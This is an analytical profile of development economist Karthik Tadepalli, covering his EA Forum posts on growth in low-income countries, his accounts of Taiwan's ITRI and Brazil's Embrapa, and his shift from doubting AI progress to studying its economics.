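# Karthik Tadepalli: career, writing, and views on AI and economic growth

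## Education and career

Karthik Tadepalli is a development economist who studies the economic effects of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. He is a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and holds a PhD in economics from the University of California, Berkeley. Between June 2022 and January 2025, he posted on the EA Forum, mostly about growth and poverty in low- and middle-income countries. He has also written a magazine article on Taiwan's chip industry and, more recently, a Substack newsletter on AI and economic growth.

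Development economics studies why some countries are poor and what raises their incomes. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources, and the EA Forum is its main public discussion site. Forum users vote on posts and comments, and the votes count toward each user's score, called karma. Tadepalli's profile shows 4,239 karma. The posts listed there have about 1,190 points in total, so most of his karma probably comes from comments.

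### From Bangalore to Berkeley

He grew up in Bangalore, studied mathematics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, and then began his doctorate at Berkeley. The earliest account of his research interests is an undated profile from the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, from when he was between the second and third years of his doctorate. It lists three agendas: technology and innovation in developing countries; trade frictions (such as tariffs and bad roads) and economic development; and energy markets in developing countries. Economics students in American doctoral programmes usually spend most of their first two years on coursework, so these were probably plans rather than finished work.

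It isn't clear why a Berkeley student had a profile at Chicago. The institute lists Berkeley as his affiliation and gives no job title, which would fit a summer programme about as well as a short research post. The one other Chicago connection is a link Tadepalli shared on the Forum in May 2023 to a prize for proposing innovations in climate change and biosecurity, on a University of Chicago website about market shaping. This is weak evidence of a role there, because people often share prizes they have nothing to do with.

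### GiveWell and the Roots of Progress fellowship

On his Forum profile, Tadepalli gives a Berkeley contact address and describes himself as researching "a wide variety of issues relevant to global health and development" and consulting as a researcher for GiveWell. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, steers donors' money to them, and publishes its reasoning. He doesn't give dates for the consulting or name any projects, and he says that nothing he writes on the Forum represents GiveWell. The disclaimer is useful because at least two of his posts propose new things to work on (climate adaptation in low-income countries, and paying farmers not to burn their crops), and a reader could easily mistake these proposals for GiveWell's own views.

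Late in his doctorate he took up a fellowship with the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that trains and supports people who write about scientific, technological and economic progress. In his text for the fellowship, he wrote that he was "finishing" the PhD and dividing his focus between development economics and the economics of science and technology. He planned a blog on technology policy in developing countries, where the two fields meet. He wanted to cover how much it matters for a country to be technologically self-sufficient, how the innovation ecosystems of China or India differ from those of the West, and what metascience policy (policy on how to fund and organise research) would look like in a poorer country.

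He justified the blog by arguing that two groups of researchers had left this gap open. Traditional development economists study catch-up growth, the growth a poorer country gets by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere, but in his view they ignore technology policy. People in progress studies, a loose field concerned with what makes science and technology advance, do think about such policy but focus overwhelmingly on rich countries. His claim about development economists seems too strong, since they have studied for decades how farmers and firms adopt new technology. It's more plausible as a complaint that they pay little attention to public research institutes and R&D policy.

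The institute's profile of him doesn't name his cohort or programme. A text in which he sets out what "my blog will focus on" would fit the Blog-Building Intensive. *Applications are now open for the 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* describes this as a 10-week programme for aspiring progress writers. If that was his route, selection was fairly competitive. In 2024, 24 fellows completed the programme out of well over 300 applicants, and for 2025 the Roots of Progress Institute chose 31 from more than 400, less than one in twelve in both years.

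He carried out part of the plan, writing about a Taiwanese research institute in *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, published in Asterisk, and about a Brazilian one on his Substack. The blog then moved to other subjects. The Roots of Progress Institute shows five of his essays next to the fellowship text. Judging by their titles, none is about technology policy in developing countries, two are about AI, and another is about video game criticism.

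### GovAI and the doctorate

Tadepalli is a Research Scholar at GovAI, a nonprofit with a parent body in the United States and a subsidiary in Britain that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. His stated interests there are the design of economic evaluations for AI models and the effect of AI on economic growth in developing countries. GovAI doesn't explain what the evaluations would involve, but they would presumably be tests that measure something closer to the value of a model's work than to an exam mark.

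Public descriptions of him differ on whether he has finished his PhD. In May 2026, the podcast notes for Ideas in Development's *How two research institutes, founded in 1973, changed Taiwan and Brazil* described him as a PhD student at Berkeley. The fellowship text describes him as finishing the PhD, and GovAI's page, which dates from July 2026 or shortly before, lists him as having it. The simplest explanation is that the descriptions were written at different times. The fellowship text is clearly old, since he wrote it when the blog was still a plan and it now appears beside essays from that blog. The podcast notes may also have been slightly out of date, since hosts often use a biography the guest sent them. GovAI's description is the best one to rely on because GovAI is his current employer, but it doesn't give a completion date.

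None of these profiles gives the title of a dissertation or working paper, and the publication lists on his GovAI page are empty. This is weak evidence about his academic output, because staff pages are often out of date and he seems to have joined recently.

### How his interests moved

Going by the profiles alone, Tadepalli's move from development economics to AI is smaller than his job title suggests. Technology in developing countries was the first of his three research agendas as a rising third-year student, and the sole subject of the blog he planned near the end of his doctorate. AI's effect on growth in those countries is the same question applied to one technology. The other two agendas, trade frictions and energy markets, do not appear in the fellowship text or at GovAI.

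The economic evaluations are the main departure from his earlier work. Nothing in his earlier statements of interest involves measuring what AI models can do, and none of his Forum post titles mentions AI. The work also differs from explaining why countries grow, because its subject is an AI model and its result is a test that other people can run.

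## Writing on growth and poverty for the EA Forum

Many effective altruists find it persuasive that economic growth improves almost every measure of wellbeing on a far larger scale than any charity can, so even a small chance of speeding it up in a big poor country looks better than buying a great many malaria nets. Tadepalli also finds this argument compelling, but in *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?* (December 2023; LMICs are low- and middle-income countries), he asks why it has achieved so little. He answers that effective altruists think about growth too abstractly. An organisation can't cost or carry out advice to "lobby for general economic liberalization".

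Tadepalli's most upvoted post, *The ones that walk away* (January 2023, 366 points), is about the EA community rather than growth. In it, a fictional Alice keeps EA's moral commitments but wants to disengage from its social side, because criticism of EA upsets her and she feels she has to defend it. His other posts include *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, *Millions in cash transfers, without spending a penny*, and a question about why organisations don't offer internships.

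### Indirect effects and inequality

His first post, *General equilibrium thinking* (June 2022), is about how effective altruists compare options. They usually hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and ask what one more dollar or worker would do. He wanted them to also estimate how other people would react, and to write that estimate down separately.

Tadepalli's example is malaria nets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar of nets does 10 units of good, and that governments respond by moving 20 cents of their own malaria money to tuberculosis, where a dollar does 6 units. The world loses 2 units of malaria prevention and gains 1.2 units of tuberculosis prevention, so the dollar does 9.2 units of good overall. A commenter objected that "general equilibrium" has an exact meaning in economics, involving several markets reaching equilibrium at once, and that Tadepalli only meant indirect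 effects. He replied that many economists use the term loosely and that his advice doesn't depend on it. The commenter was probably right about the term, but the advice seems sound either way.

Two months later he turned to the value of growth in *Inequality is a problem for EA and economic growth*, which starts from the fact that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot. In his toy economy, Alice earns $80, Bob earns $20, and each person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their income. If they share $10 of growth equally, total wellbeing rises by 0.28. If Alice gets $8 and Bob gets $2, in proportion to their incomes, it rises by only 0.19. (The text of the post gives this split as $7 and $3, but the calculation uses $8 and $2.) So even someone who only wants to maximise total wellbeing has a reason to care who gets the growth.

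To see how much this matters, he adapted the model in Tom Davidson's *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, which Davidson wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson was evaluating research spending. Tadepalli took out the discounts specific to research and got a value of 169X for raising productivity growth worldwide, on a scale where a cash transfer to someone in extreme poverty is worth 100X. He then replaced the logarithm with a more general formula for the wellbeing a person gets from income c:

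u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

Here η determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. As η approaches 1, the formula becomes the logarithm, and a dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer. At η = 1.5, which he took from studies of people's actual decisions, it's worth about a thirtieth as much.

In the original version, this change cut the value of growth by 90%, from 169X to 16X, and Tadepalli concluded that effective altruists should favour conventional programmes for the extreme poor. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy then checked the spreadsheet and found that Tadepalli had applied the new formula to the benefits of growth but had left the benefits of cash transfers in logarithms. Applying the formula to both gave a value of 130X, roughly a quarter below the starting figure. Tadepalli replied that Berger was "absolutely right", added "(small)"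 to the title and rewrote the conclusions, but he left in one sentence about a "tremendous" reduction.

The correction was bigger than the new title suggests, because growth looks far worse than cash transfers at 16X but better at 130X. He separately adjusted for who has received the growth, using American income data since 1976, and this lowered the original 169X by 36%, to 108X. If the two adjustments multiply, which isn't obvious, growth ends up at about 83X, a little below cash transfers.

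The 36% figure is hard to apply elsewhere. Tadepalli defends applying it worldwide by arguing that the United States is about as unequal as China, India or Indonesia. But that compares levels of inequality, while the adjustment depends on who gets the new income. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can rank growth against cash without knowing what the growth costs to produce. Tadepalli granted that he hadn't compared the two rigorously.

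### Leaving the farm

Of his posts, the three collected as *What we know about economic growth in LMICs* (December 2023 to February 2024) best address his own complaint about abstraction. They summarise academic research for readers who might start or fund a project, and he asks people to read them "with an entrepreneurial eye". He leaves out subjects where he sees no prospect of a useful intervention, including the quality of institutions, which economists have written about extensively. The posts therefore only partly explain why poor countries are poor.

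The first post is about how workers move out of agriculture, which employs 45% of India's workforce and 2% of America's. Tadepalli says every rich country has made this move. Better farming can encourage it by letting fewer people feed everyone, but it also makes farming pay better, which gives people a reason to stay. The evidence comes largely from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties from the 1960s. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) found that it raised incomes dramatically, while Moscona (2019) found no income gains and less urbanisation.

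Tadepalli thinks both studies have serious problems. The new varieties arrived as East Asia's boom began, so Gollin and colleagues may have measured the effects of the boom. Moscona's method, which relies on how well each country's land suits the new crops, gives noisy results. Tadepalli concludes that better farming will push people into other work if it saves labour, or if the country trades little, so that farmers can't sell the extra food abroad. His direct evidence on trade is Moscona's study, which he calls "noisy and unreliable" in a footnote. He says the labour-saving condition is more robust.

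He is much surer about education. Porzio and colleagues (2022) found that half of the shift out of farming comes from new generations entering other jobs, rather than from farmers switching. They attribute 20% of the whole shift to education, even after accounting for uneducated people becoming more likely to stay when their educated neighbours leave.

He also doubts that workers are stuck on farms. Non-farm jobs pay more on average, so many development organisations help people move. But when Hamory and colleagues (2020) followed people who actually switched, their wages rose by only 8–40% of the average gap. On this reading, most of the gap exists because farm workers have less schooling and skill, so moving them without training them wouldn't do much. Tadepalli says in the main text that he considers this settled, but he writes in a footnote that "It's not a settled question", which seems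 closer to the truth. People who switch may be the ones who find it easiest, such as those living at the edge of a city, and their gains may be a poor guide to what others would gain by moving permanently from a remote village.

People who leave farming today mostly go into services. This worries Tadepalli because factories can export, grow large and employ people without much schooling, while most services can't. In India, growth in services raised living standards, but mainly for well-off people in cities. He hopes trade in services will grow, though when a reader asked about AI, he guessed that poor countries would be slow to adopt it.

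The best objection in the comments came from the user Larks, who asked why some countries couldn't specialise in farming and get rich that way, as Argentina once did. Tadepalli first answered that no country ever had. After reading about Argentina, he admitted that he didn't have "a great story about it". His tentative explanation, which is plausible, was that food made up most of world trade and consumption at the time, and that demand for it is now too small, relative to a richer world economy, to support the same path. Another reader raised New Zealand, which is an easier case for him because it exports a lot of food but only 6% of its people work in farming.

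### Why firms stay small

Tadepalli opened the second post by admitting that he had treated the move out of farming as doctrine. This time he gave his reasons for focusing on firms. A country's output is the sum of what its firms produce, so if firms grow on average and the weak ones close, the country will grow. He calls this the closest thing to a sufficient condition for growth. Its weakness is that it's close to true by definition and leaves open how to make firms grow. But people can run experiments on that question, and he has better evidence here than anywhere else in the series. He made the case for focusing on firms to a wider audience in *Want Growth?*, published in the magazine Asterisk.

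He was convinced by Hsieh and Klenow's (2014) comparison of firm growth across countries. An American firm that survives ten years has, on average, tripled its workforce, while surviving firms in India hardly grow at all and those in Mexico do only somewhat better. In India, Indonesia and Mexico, 97% of firms have fewer than ten employees. Many of these are informal businesses, which he sees as a last resort for people who can't find a steady job. He notes that Hsieh and Klenow don't show registered firms separately, so it's unclear how much of the stagnation informality explains.

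Tadepalli concludes that fragmented markets are "possibly the biggest barrier" to firm growth, since a firm with a handful of customers gains little from improving. Jensen and Miller (2018) studied boat-builders in India, where fishermen used to buy from builders in their own village. Once the fishermen had mobile phones, they sold their catch farther away and saw other builders' boats. The number of builders fell by 60%, and the best ones grew. In an experiment in Uganda, maize farmers improved the quality of their crop only when they could sell it to a larger market. The most obvious remedy Tadepalli suggests is better roads.

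The rest of the post is about how firms learn. Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave Indian textile firms free management consulting and found less waste, better quality and higher output per worker. By a rough calculation, the extra profit would have covered the consultants' full fee. Giorcelli and Li (2023) studied Chinese plants that had Soviet machines but no training because China and the Soviet Union split. Those plants lost their advantage within 20 years, about as long as the machines lasted, while plants that had also received training stayed ahead for decades. Exporting seems to teach firms too. Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017) gave randomly chosen Egyptian rug makers the chance to export, and their rugs became much better. When asked to make a standard rug, the exporters were also faster than other firms.

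He thinks management training very likely works, but says nobody knows the best way to deliver it. He leaves open why the Indian firms, most of them over 20 years old, hadn't adopted practices that weren't secret and would have made them money.

### Too few jobs

In the third post, Tadepalli argues that the official unemployment rate in developing countries, about 5–6% and similar to that in rich countries, leaves out most people who can't find jobs. In low-income countries, 80% of employment is self-employment. Donovan and colleagues (2023) found that self-employed people move into wage jobs at about the same rate as unemployed people and earn similar wages in those jobs. Breza and colleagues (2021) estimate that at least 24% of rural self-employment in India's lean season, when farms need few workers, exists only because people can't find jobs. Tadepalli extrapolates, "heroically" in his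 words, to a true unemployment rate of 25% in low-income countries.

That number is probably too high, because it extends a lean-season figure from Indian villages to whole countries and whole years. Later in the same post, he reports that village labour markets work well in the peak season. The more modest claim, that official figures miss many people who want a job, is well supported.

Tadepalli thinks social pressure stops wages from falling far enough for employers to hire these people. Kaur (2018) found that village wages in India rise after good rains but don't fall after bad ones. In Kenya, 73% of day labourers at places where they wait for work said their peers would stop talking to them if they accepted less than the going wage. When researchers offered jobs privately, workers were 25 percentage points more likely to accept a wage 10% below the going wage.

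He then cites an Indian experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues (2022) that seems to support a different explanation. Improving a government scheme that guarantees rural work raised both private wages and private employment. He reads this as a sign that village employers have enough power to hold wages and hiring down. Pushing wages up can create jobs if employers are holding them down, but should reduce employment if wages are already too high. Both explanations may be right in different places, but he doesn't say which matters more, and the choice of policy depends on it.

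He also reports that wages roughly double over a working life in rich countries but rise by only half in poor ones. Differences in education account for about a third of that gap, and a lack of training at work accounts for another third. Firms have little reason to train people who will soon leave, so he suggests subsidising training. He admits that this post has fewer tested solutions than the others.

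### Growth theory and AI

In September 2024 Tadepalli published a reading list on growth theory for effective altruists, with his own summaries. It's the only post where he directly connects his interest in development with AI, because he thought growth theory could help with both.

Older models explained growth by the accumulation of machines and buildings. They usually describe output with a formula that Nguyen (2025) gives in a set of reading-group slides, Y = AK^αL^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If α is one third, a country that multiplies its capital by eight only doubles its output, since the cube root of eight is two. Growth from capital alone therefore runs out. Ideas are different because everyone can use the same one at once. In the kind of model that the economist Chad Jones developed, new ideas also get harder to find as technology advances.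 *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* includes the abstract in which Jones gives the central result:

long-run growth rate = degree of increasing returns × growth rate of research effort

When ideas, people and machines all grow by the same proportion, output grows by more than that proportion, and the degree of increasing returns measures how much more. If it is 0.4 and research effort grows by 5% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year in the long run. If AI systems could do research and effort grew by 25% a year, the economy would grow by 10% a year. A single jump in the number of researchers would speed up growth only temporarily.

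This is why research matters so much in Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), the most direct treatment of AI on the list. In Tadepalli's summary, AI has modest effects when it automates production and dramatic effects only when it automates research. But he thinks effective altruists overrate idea-based models, and he prefers to set them beside Jones and Liu (2024), in which technology has to take the form of machines. If that's right, AI could invent a thousand new technologies and growth would still be slow until factories could make them efficiently, and advanced robots might matter more than many new ideas. In Klette and Kortum's model, firms also have to adopt the improvements, which workers may resist. Tadepalli said he would defend his view of the difference between these models "another day", but neither of his two later Forum posts discusses it.

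For poor countries, he recommends work on misallocation, in which weak firms hold on to workers and capital that better firms could use. By his account of Hsieh and Klenow (2009), eliminating misallocation would raise productivity in India and China two- or threefold. But the United States is 6 to 30 times richer, so something else has to explain most of the gap. He also warns that the standard method may overstate misallocation. More generally, he advises treating a growth model as a story in precise language, which can't prove that anything is true.

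### Changing rich countries' policies

His last listed post, *Long-distance development policy* (January 2025), discusses economist Nathan Nunn's argument that rich countries could help most by dropping policies that hurt poor ones. The main example is a 2003 American duty on Vietnamese catfish. Brambilla and colleagues (2012) found that households specialising in catfish lost 40% of their real income per person. Tadepalli suggests targeting narrow issues such as business visas and the fees on money that migrants send home, which cost around $50 billion a year. He thinks technical changes like these can avoid the big political fights over trade and immigration.

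A commenter replied that free trade is a 250-year-old cause that already has rich backers, that immigration faces even stronger opposition, and that remittance fees mostly reflect the cost of reaching people without bank accounts. This is a strong objection, because effective altruists usually look for neglected causes. Tadepalli's examples show that such reforms could be valuable, but not what extra money would achieve. He says in the post that comparing the reforms with GiveWell's top charities wouldn't be interesting, but donors choosing between the two would need that comparison.

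### Why effective altruists chose health

In a later comment, Tadepalli explained why the movement had favoured health programmes over development programmes. He said health programmes such as malaria nets have more research behind them, including more randomised trials. They are also cheap because they mostly deliver commodities like nets and pills, while the development programmes that work tend to need more staff time and tailoring for each person. He also gave historical reasons. GiveWell looked for the cheapest and best-proven options, and others followed. Philosophers such as Toby Ord used health examples to show how much charities differ, and people in global health already measured cost-effectiveness.

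His growth series has the same problem. When a reader of the first post asked for benefit-cost ratios of projects that move people out of farming, Tadepalli didn't know of any estimates, because academic papers rarely study a concrete intervention and don't measure its cost when they do. The reader had found an estimate that the benefits of agricultural research were 33 times the cost, compared with 2.4 times for cash transfers in Kenya. Tadepalli said he was "pretty bullish" on agricultural research.

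## How poor countries can adopt and develop technology

Tadepalli's main argument about technology policy is that a poor country can both adopt foreign technology and invent its own. Many economists think poor countries should leave inventing to rich ones, because a country with few scientists gains little from research and a lot from copying. In a May 2026 interview for Ideas in Development, Tadepalli pointed to Taiwan and Brazil, which each founded a public research institute in 1973. Taiwan's institute helped create its chip industry. Brazil's did agricultural research and helped turn a country that had sometimes relied on food aid into one of the world's largest agricultural exporters.

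His argument depends on absorptive capacity, economists' term for the skill needed to use technology from elsewhere. A blueprint is of little use to people who don't understand it, so a country has to train engineers and scientists even if it only wants to copy. They can then also improve what they copied or invent something that suits local conditions better. A government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on foreign licences and how much on its own research, and Tadepalli's two cases support rather different answers.

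### Taiwan's chip industry

Tadepalli's March 2026 article in Asterisk is about the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which Taiwan's government set up to move local electronics firms into more advanced work. In 1973 Taiwan's income per person was about $8,000 in today's prices, similar to that of Nicaragua or Bangladesh now. Its electronics firms mostly assembled products for Western companies, which went there for cheap labour. ITRI started with 400 employees, of whom 10 had PhDs, and a budget of $16 million in today's money.

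ITRI's first big step was to license chip technology from RCA, then a leading American chipmaker, for $10 million. That was probably more than ITRI's entire starting budget, assuming the figure is in 1970s dollars. The deal included a year of training in RCA's American plants, where different groups of engineers studied chip design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment in Florida. Tadepalli considers this training the most important part of the deal, because much of what makes a chip factory work is tacit knowledge that people pick up on the production line and can't easily write down.

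Back in Taiwan, the engineers opened a pilot factory in 1977. Within six months, 70% of its chips worked, compared with 50% at RCA's own plants. Tadepalli found no record of how they did it. He guesses in a footnote that they followed RCA's process more carefully than RCA did, because ITRI's survival depended on the factory.

In 1980 ITRI gave the factory, the instructions and key engineers to a new company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which was Taiwan's most profitable company by 1985. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now one of the most valuable companies in the world, also began as an ITRI programme, which aimed to develop advanced chips for computers. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, doubted that Taiwan's chips could compete globally, so he turned the programme into a company that would only manufacture chips for other firms. The Dutch company Philips supplied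 capital and technology, and ITRI supplied staff and training.

ITRI then came into conflict with the industry it had helped create. In 1990 it began developing a more advanced generation of chips, and the chairman of UMC, itself an ITRI spin-off, complained that ITRI's government-subsidised spin-offs would have an unfair advantage. In 1993 the economics ministry cancelled the annual budget that ITRI's founding terms had guaranteed. Tadepalli doesn't see this as much of a tragedy, since by then private firms could do better research than ITRI.

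Taiwan mostly adopted technology from abroad. Its first chip process came from RCA and TSMC's early technology came from Philips, while Taiwan's own contributions were higher yields and a new kind of business. Engineers who had trained at RCA later helped lead UMC and TSMC, which is good evidence that training makes later innovation possible, but weaker evidence that a poor country should pay for original research early on.

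### What ITRI did well

Tadepalli draws three lessons from ITRI: start small, build skills in industry, and align the institute's incentives with those of private firms.

ITRI started small by making chips for electronic watches, an older kind with features 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Advanced computers needed 3-micron chips, which required cleaner factories than Taiwan could reliably provide. Tadepalli contrasts this with Plan Calcul, a French programme that tried to create a rival to IBM and failed despite large subsidies. He says France lacked an electronics industry that could absorb the technology. That seems too strong, since France already had a well-known computer maker, Bull. But France chose a much harder target than watch chips, so the example still supports his advice.

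ITRI built skills in industry partly by encouraging its own staff to leave. It aimed for 15% to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers in the nearby Hsinchu Science Park had worked at ITRI. A private company would lose from this turnover, but ITRI's job was to improve the whole industry. It also paid for employees to study at Stanford and MIT, at an average cost of $400,000 each. Other countries would find its recruitment harder to copy, because Taiwanese graduates could meet their military service requirement by working at ITRI for four years. This brought in 400 top engineering graduates a year.

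Tadepalli argues that ITRI needed firms to defend its budget, so it gave them benefits they would not want to lose. For example, it duplicated photomasks, the templates used to put a circuit's pattern onto a chip. Taiwanese firms couldn't do this themselves, and buying the service abroad would have been very expensive. ITRI also raised money for UMC and TSMC from existing firms, which then shared in the profits. He admits that not every country could do the same. Taiwan's electronics industry was big enough to have political influence, but its profits and technology were poor enough that it wanted help.

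### Research support or subsidies

Tadepalli also uses ITRI to argue that research support pushes firms to upgrade in a way that subsidies don't. He starts from the familiar problem that industrial policy may direct money to politically connected firms rather than productive ones. A subsidy or protective tariff raises a firm's profits even if the firm changes nothing. The government can demand improvements in return, but powerful firms can lobby against enforcement. By contrast, a firm earns nothing from a blueprint for a chip factory until it builds the factory and makes chips. Research support therefore rewards only firms that are willing to upgrade, and officials don't have to check whether they have.

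He accepts that this makes research support harder to sustain politically. Firms that would welcome cash may see a research institute as a waste of money or a source of new competitors.

The argument is sound for blueprints, but a firm that wants to upgrade may not have the money to build a factory. VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research, describes a Brazilian programme that subsidised firms' R&D. The programme produced long-term growth by helping firms that were short of finance to adopt foreign technology and expand into markets with high tariffs. This is a partial counterexample, because subsidies and tariffs seem to have helped, but a subsidy for R&D is more conditional than the cash Tadepalli has in mind.

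Taiwan didn't rely on research support alone either. UMC received a working factory as a gift, and companies in the science park got cheap loans, tax benefits and tariff exemptions on inputs. Even photomask duplication was closer to a subsidy than to a transfer of knowledge, because it lowered firms' costs without requiring them to learn anything. Knowledge is probably harder to waste than cash, but ITRI's history can't show how much the knowledge would have achieved without the money.

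### Farming Brazil's savanna

Brazil is a better case for original research because it had already tried copying. From the 1950s, rural advisers taught Brazilian farmers methods based on American practice, and internal evaluations found that farmers who got the advice did no better than those who didn't. The advice suited Iowa, but much of Brazil is tropical. In 1973 the military government founded Embrapa, a public corporation for agricultural research, to develop technology that would work in Brazil.

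Embrapa is best known for opening up the Cerrado, a savanna in central Brazil, to farming. The soil there had few nutrients and was so acidic that crops couldn't absorb nutrients even when farmers added fertiliser. The climate was also hotter and drier than in the south, where most of Brazil's farms were. Embrapa's researchers neutralised the acid with lime, developed fertilisers for the nutrients the soil lacked, and bred soybeans that could stand the heat.

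Soybeans naturally grow in temperate climates. In *Public R&D Meets Economic Development*, Akerman, Moscona and colleagues (2026) date Embrapa's first variety for tropical latitudes to 1980 and say Embrapa has since developed about 200 more. The Cerrado's share of Brazil's soy rose from at most 5% in the 1970s to 42% in 2006. According to the write-up of Tadepalli's interview, the share is now about 70%, and Embrapa has unlocked an area three times the size of Texas. That is roughly the size of the whole Cerrado, so the area under crops must be smaller.

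Embrapa chose its priorities using induced innovation, which means aiming research at whichever input is scarce and expensive. In nineteenth-century America that input was labour, so inventors worked on machines to replace farm workers. In Brazil it was productive land, which despite the country's size was concentrated near São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, where growing cities were pushing up prices. Making the Cerrado usable was a way to get cheaper land and therefore cheaper food.

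The work needed scientists, and Tadepalli says Embrapa spent about 20% of its budget in its first decade sending staff abroad for PhDs. In a 2025 case study, SOAS, a university in London, gives the same share for all staff education and training from 1974 to 1982, so the share for foreign PhDs was probably lower. It was still a large investment for an institute with no major results yet.

The evidence that this investment paid off is much better than Tadepalli's evidence for ITRI. Akerman and colleagues compared places whose climate and soil resembled those around a new Embrapa lab with less similar places, before and after the lab opened. Farm productivity rose more in the similar places, including those far from any lab, and the gains appeared only in crops that Embrapa worked on. Using these results in a model, they estimate that Embrapa raised Brazil's agricultural productivity by 110%,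 about 39% of the country's total growth in agricultural productivity since 1970, and that the benefits were 17 times the cost.

The same study complicates one lesson from the interview, to pick a focused bet. In the model, putting Embrapa's whole budget into a single centre in Rio would have cut the benefits by more than two thirds, and single centres elsewhere would have done almost as badly on average. Embrapa did concentrate on certain crops, but most of its value came from having labs in many environments. A poor country with varied land might therefore do badly with one excellent institute in its capital.

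Besides research, SOAS attributes Brazil's success to subsidised credit, cheaper imported inputs and experienced farmers who moved to the Cerrado from the south. It also lists serious harms, including lost biodiversity, forced removals and a more unequal distribution of land. Akerman and colleagues found no sign that Embrapa's research itself changed farm sizes or increased inequality, so the more unequal distribution of land may have had other causes. Their benefit-cost ratio presumably leaves out the environmental damage, since they calculate it from farm productivity.

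### Could other countries do the same?

Tadepalli acknowledges that his cases suffer from survivorship bias. People write about ITRI and Embrapa because they succeeded, while institutes that failed unnoticed may have followed the same advice. He replies that successes in technology policy are so rare that even biased lessons are worth having. This reply is weak because if many failed institutes also trained their staff abroad, training can't explain why these two succeeded and the others didn't, and a government that copied it could spend a lot for nothing. The failure he discusses most, Plan Calcul, isn't a close comparison because it supported companies rather than a research institute.

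The Brazilian study partly addresses this problem because its estimate covers all of Embrapa's spending, including on failures such as a cassava programme that hasn't produced any commercial varieties. But Embrapa as a whole was a success, so another country can't use the study to predict what its own institute would achieve.

Tadepalli also says in the Asterisk article that it is hard to credit ITRI with Taiwan's growth. Other East Asian economies grew quickly in the same period, so ITRI may have mattered less than whatever these economies had in common. VoxDev's *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle* mentions export subsidies, state-directed credit and land reform as influences on growth across the region. It is much easier to credit ITRI with Taiwan's chip industry, since UMC and TSMC came directly out of it.

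A reader commenting on the interview at Ideas in Development argued that both institutes depended on a government that would protect them through a decade without visible returns. The reader compared them with CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres that has done real science in sub-Saharan Africa for five decades. No country there has had a transformation on the scale of the Cerrado's, which the reader attributes to CGIAR answering to scattered foreign donors instead of one committed government. The comparison is imperfect because African countries also differ from Brazil in their roads, markets and access to credit. But the institutes' slow starts support the reader's main point. ITRI took seven years to produce its first company, and Akerman and colleagues find that Embrapa had little effect on productivity in its first decade.

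Tadepalli thinks institutes can earn some of this protection. In his account, Embrapa avoided party politics, made allies on all sides and worked hard on publicity. For its tenth anniversary it ran a television advert in which a herd of cattle marched into São Paulo. Its sister agency Embrater, which advised farmers, was less careful. Some of its officials backed Lula in the 1989 presidential election. Lula lost, and the winner closed the agency almost immediately.

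Another reader doubted that Embrapa was non-partisan. The reader argued that it mainly helped large commercial farms, whose owners leaned right, while Embrater worked more with smallholders, who leaned left, and that the new government was centre-right. If so, it survived partly because the government shared the politics of the farmers Embrapa helped. Publicity and useful services may still help an institute keep its funding once it has results. But a new institute has little to advertise and few grateful customers, so in its first years it depends on politicians who are willing to wait.

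## From doubting AI progress to studying its economics

In a Forum comment from April 2026 or later, Tadepalli recalls that he used to consider AI a "nothingburger" and dismissed a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 as "ludicrously optimistic". He now thinks the AI safety community, the people who try to stop AI from causing catastrophes, was right about how fast AI would advance and, if anything, expected too little progress.

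He was commenting on Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot*, which appeared on the Forum on 15 April 2026. Matthews, then a journalist, was taken aback by how much people talked about AI at a 2015 EA conference, and wrote an article worrying that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was chasing a technology that didn't exist. He now calls this a plain mistake and blames the habits of assuming that mainstream institutions would have reacted if AI were such a big deal and of distrusting anything that sounded like futurism. Tadepalli admits a similar mistake but doesn't say what changed his mind.

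Another user in the same discussion doubted that the AI safety community had achieved much. This user argued that science fiction had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and that companies would have tried to make AI reliable anyway because customers want that. Tadepalli called this "a different debate". He thought the community had been right about AI's trajectory, and that this was enough reason to side with Matthews.

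Here Tadepalli concedes only that AI is advancing fast. Someone can accept this without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe or make the world economy grow ten times as quickly. He leaves open whether the community has reduced the danger, and he doesn't say how large he thinks the danger is or mention economic growth.

### The forecast he had dismissed

The forecast is the "bio anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime. She then projected when someone could afford that much.

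Tadepalli seems to have misremembered the year. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. He may have been thinking of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The five-year difference hardly affects his point, since he found the whole idea ludicrous. He can't have dismissed the report before 2020, which helps date his doubts.

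By September 2024 he took AI seriously enough to recommend growth theory as a way of thinking about it. In another comment, probably from 2025, he wrote that he didn't see AI companies crashing if the American government would give them virtually as much support as they needed. His reasoning was more about politics than technology, since a government can keep a company alive whether or not its products transform anything.

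### An argument he doubts

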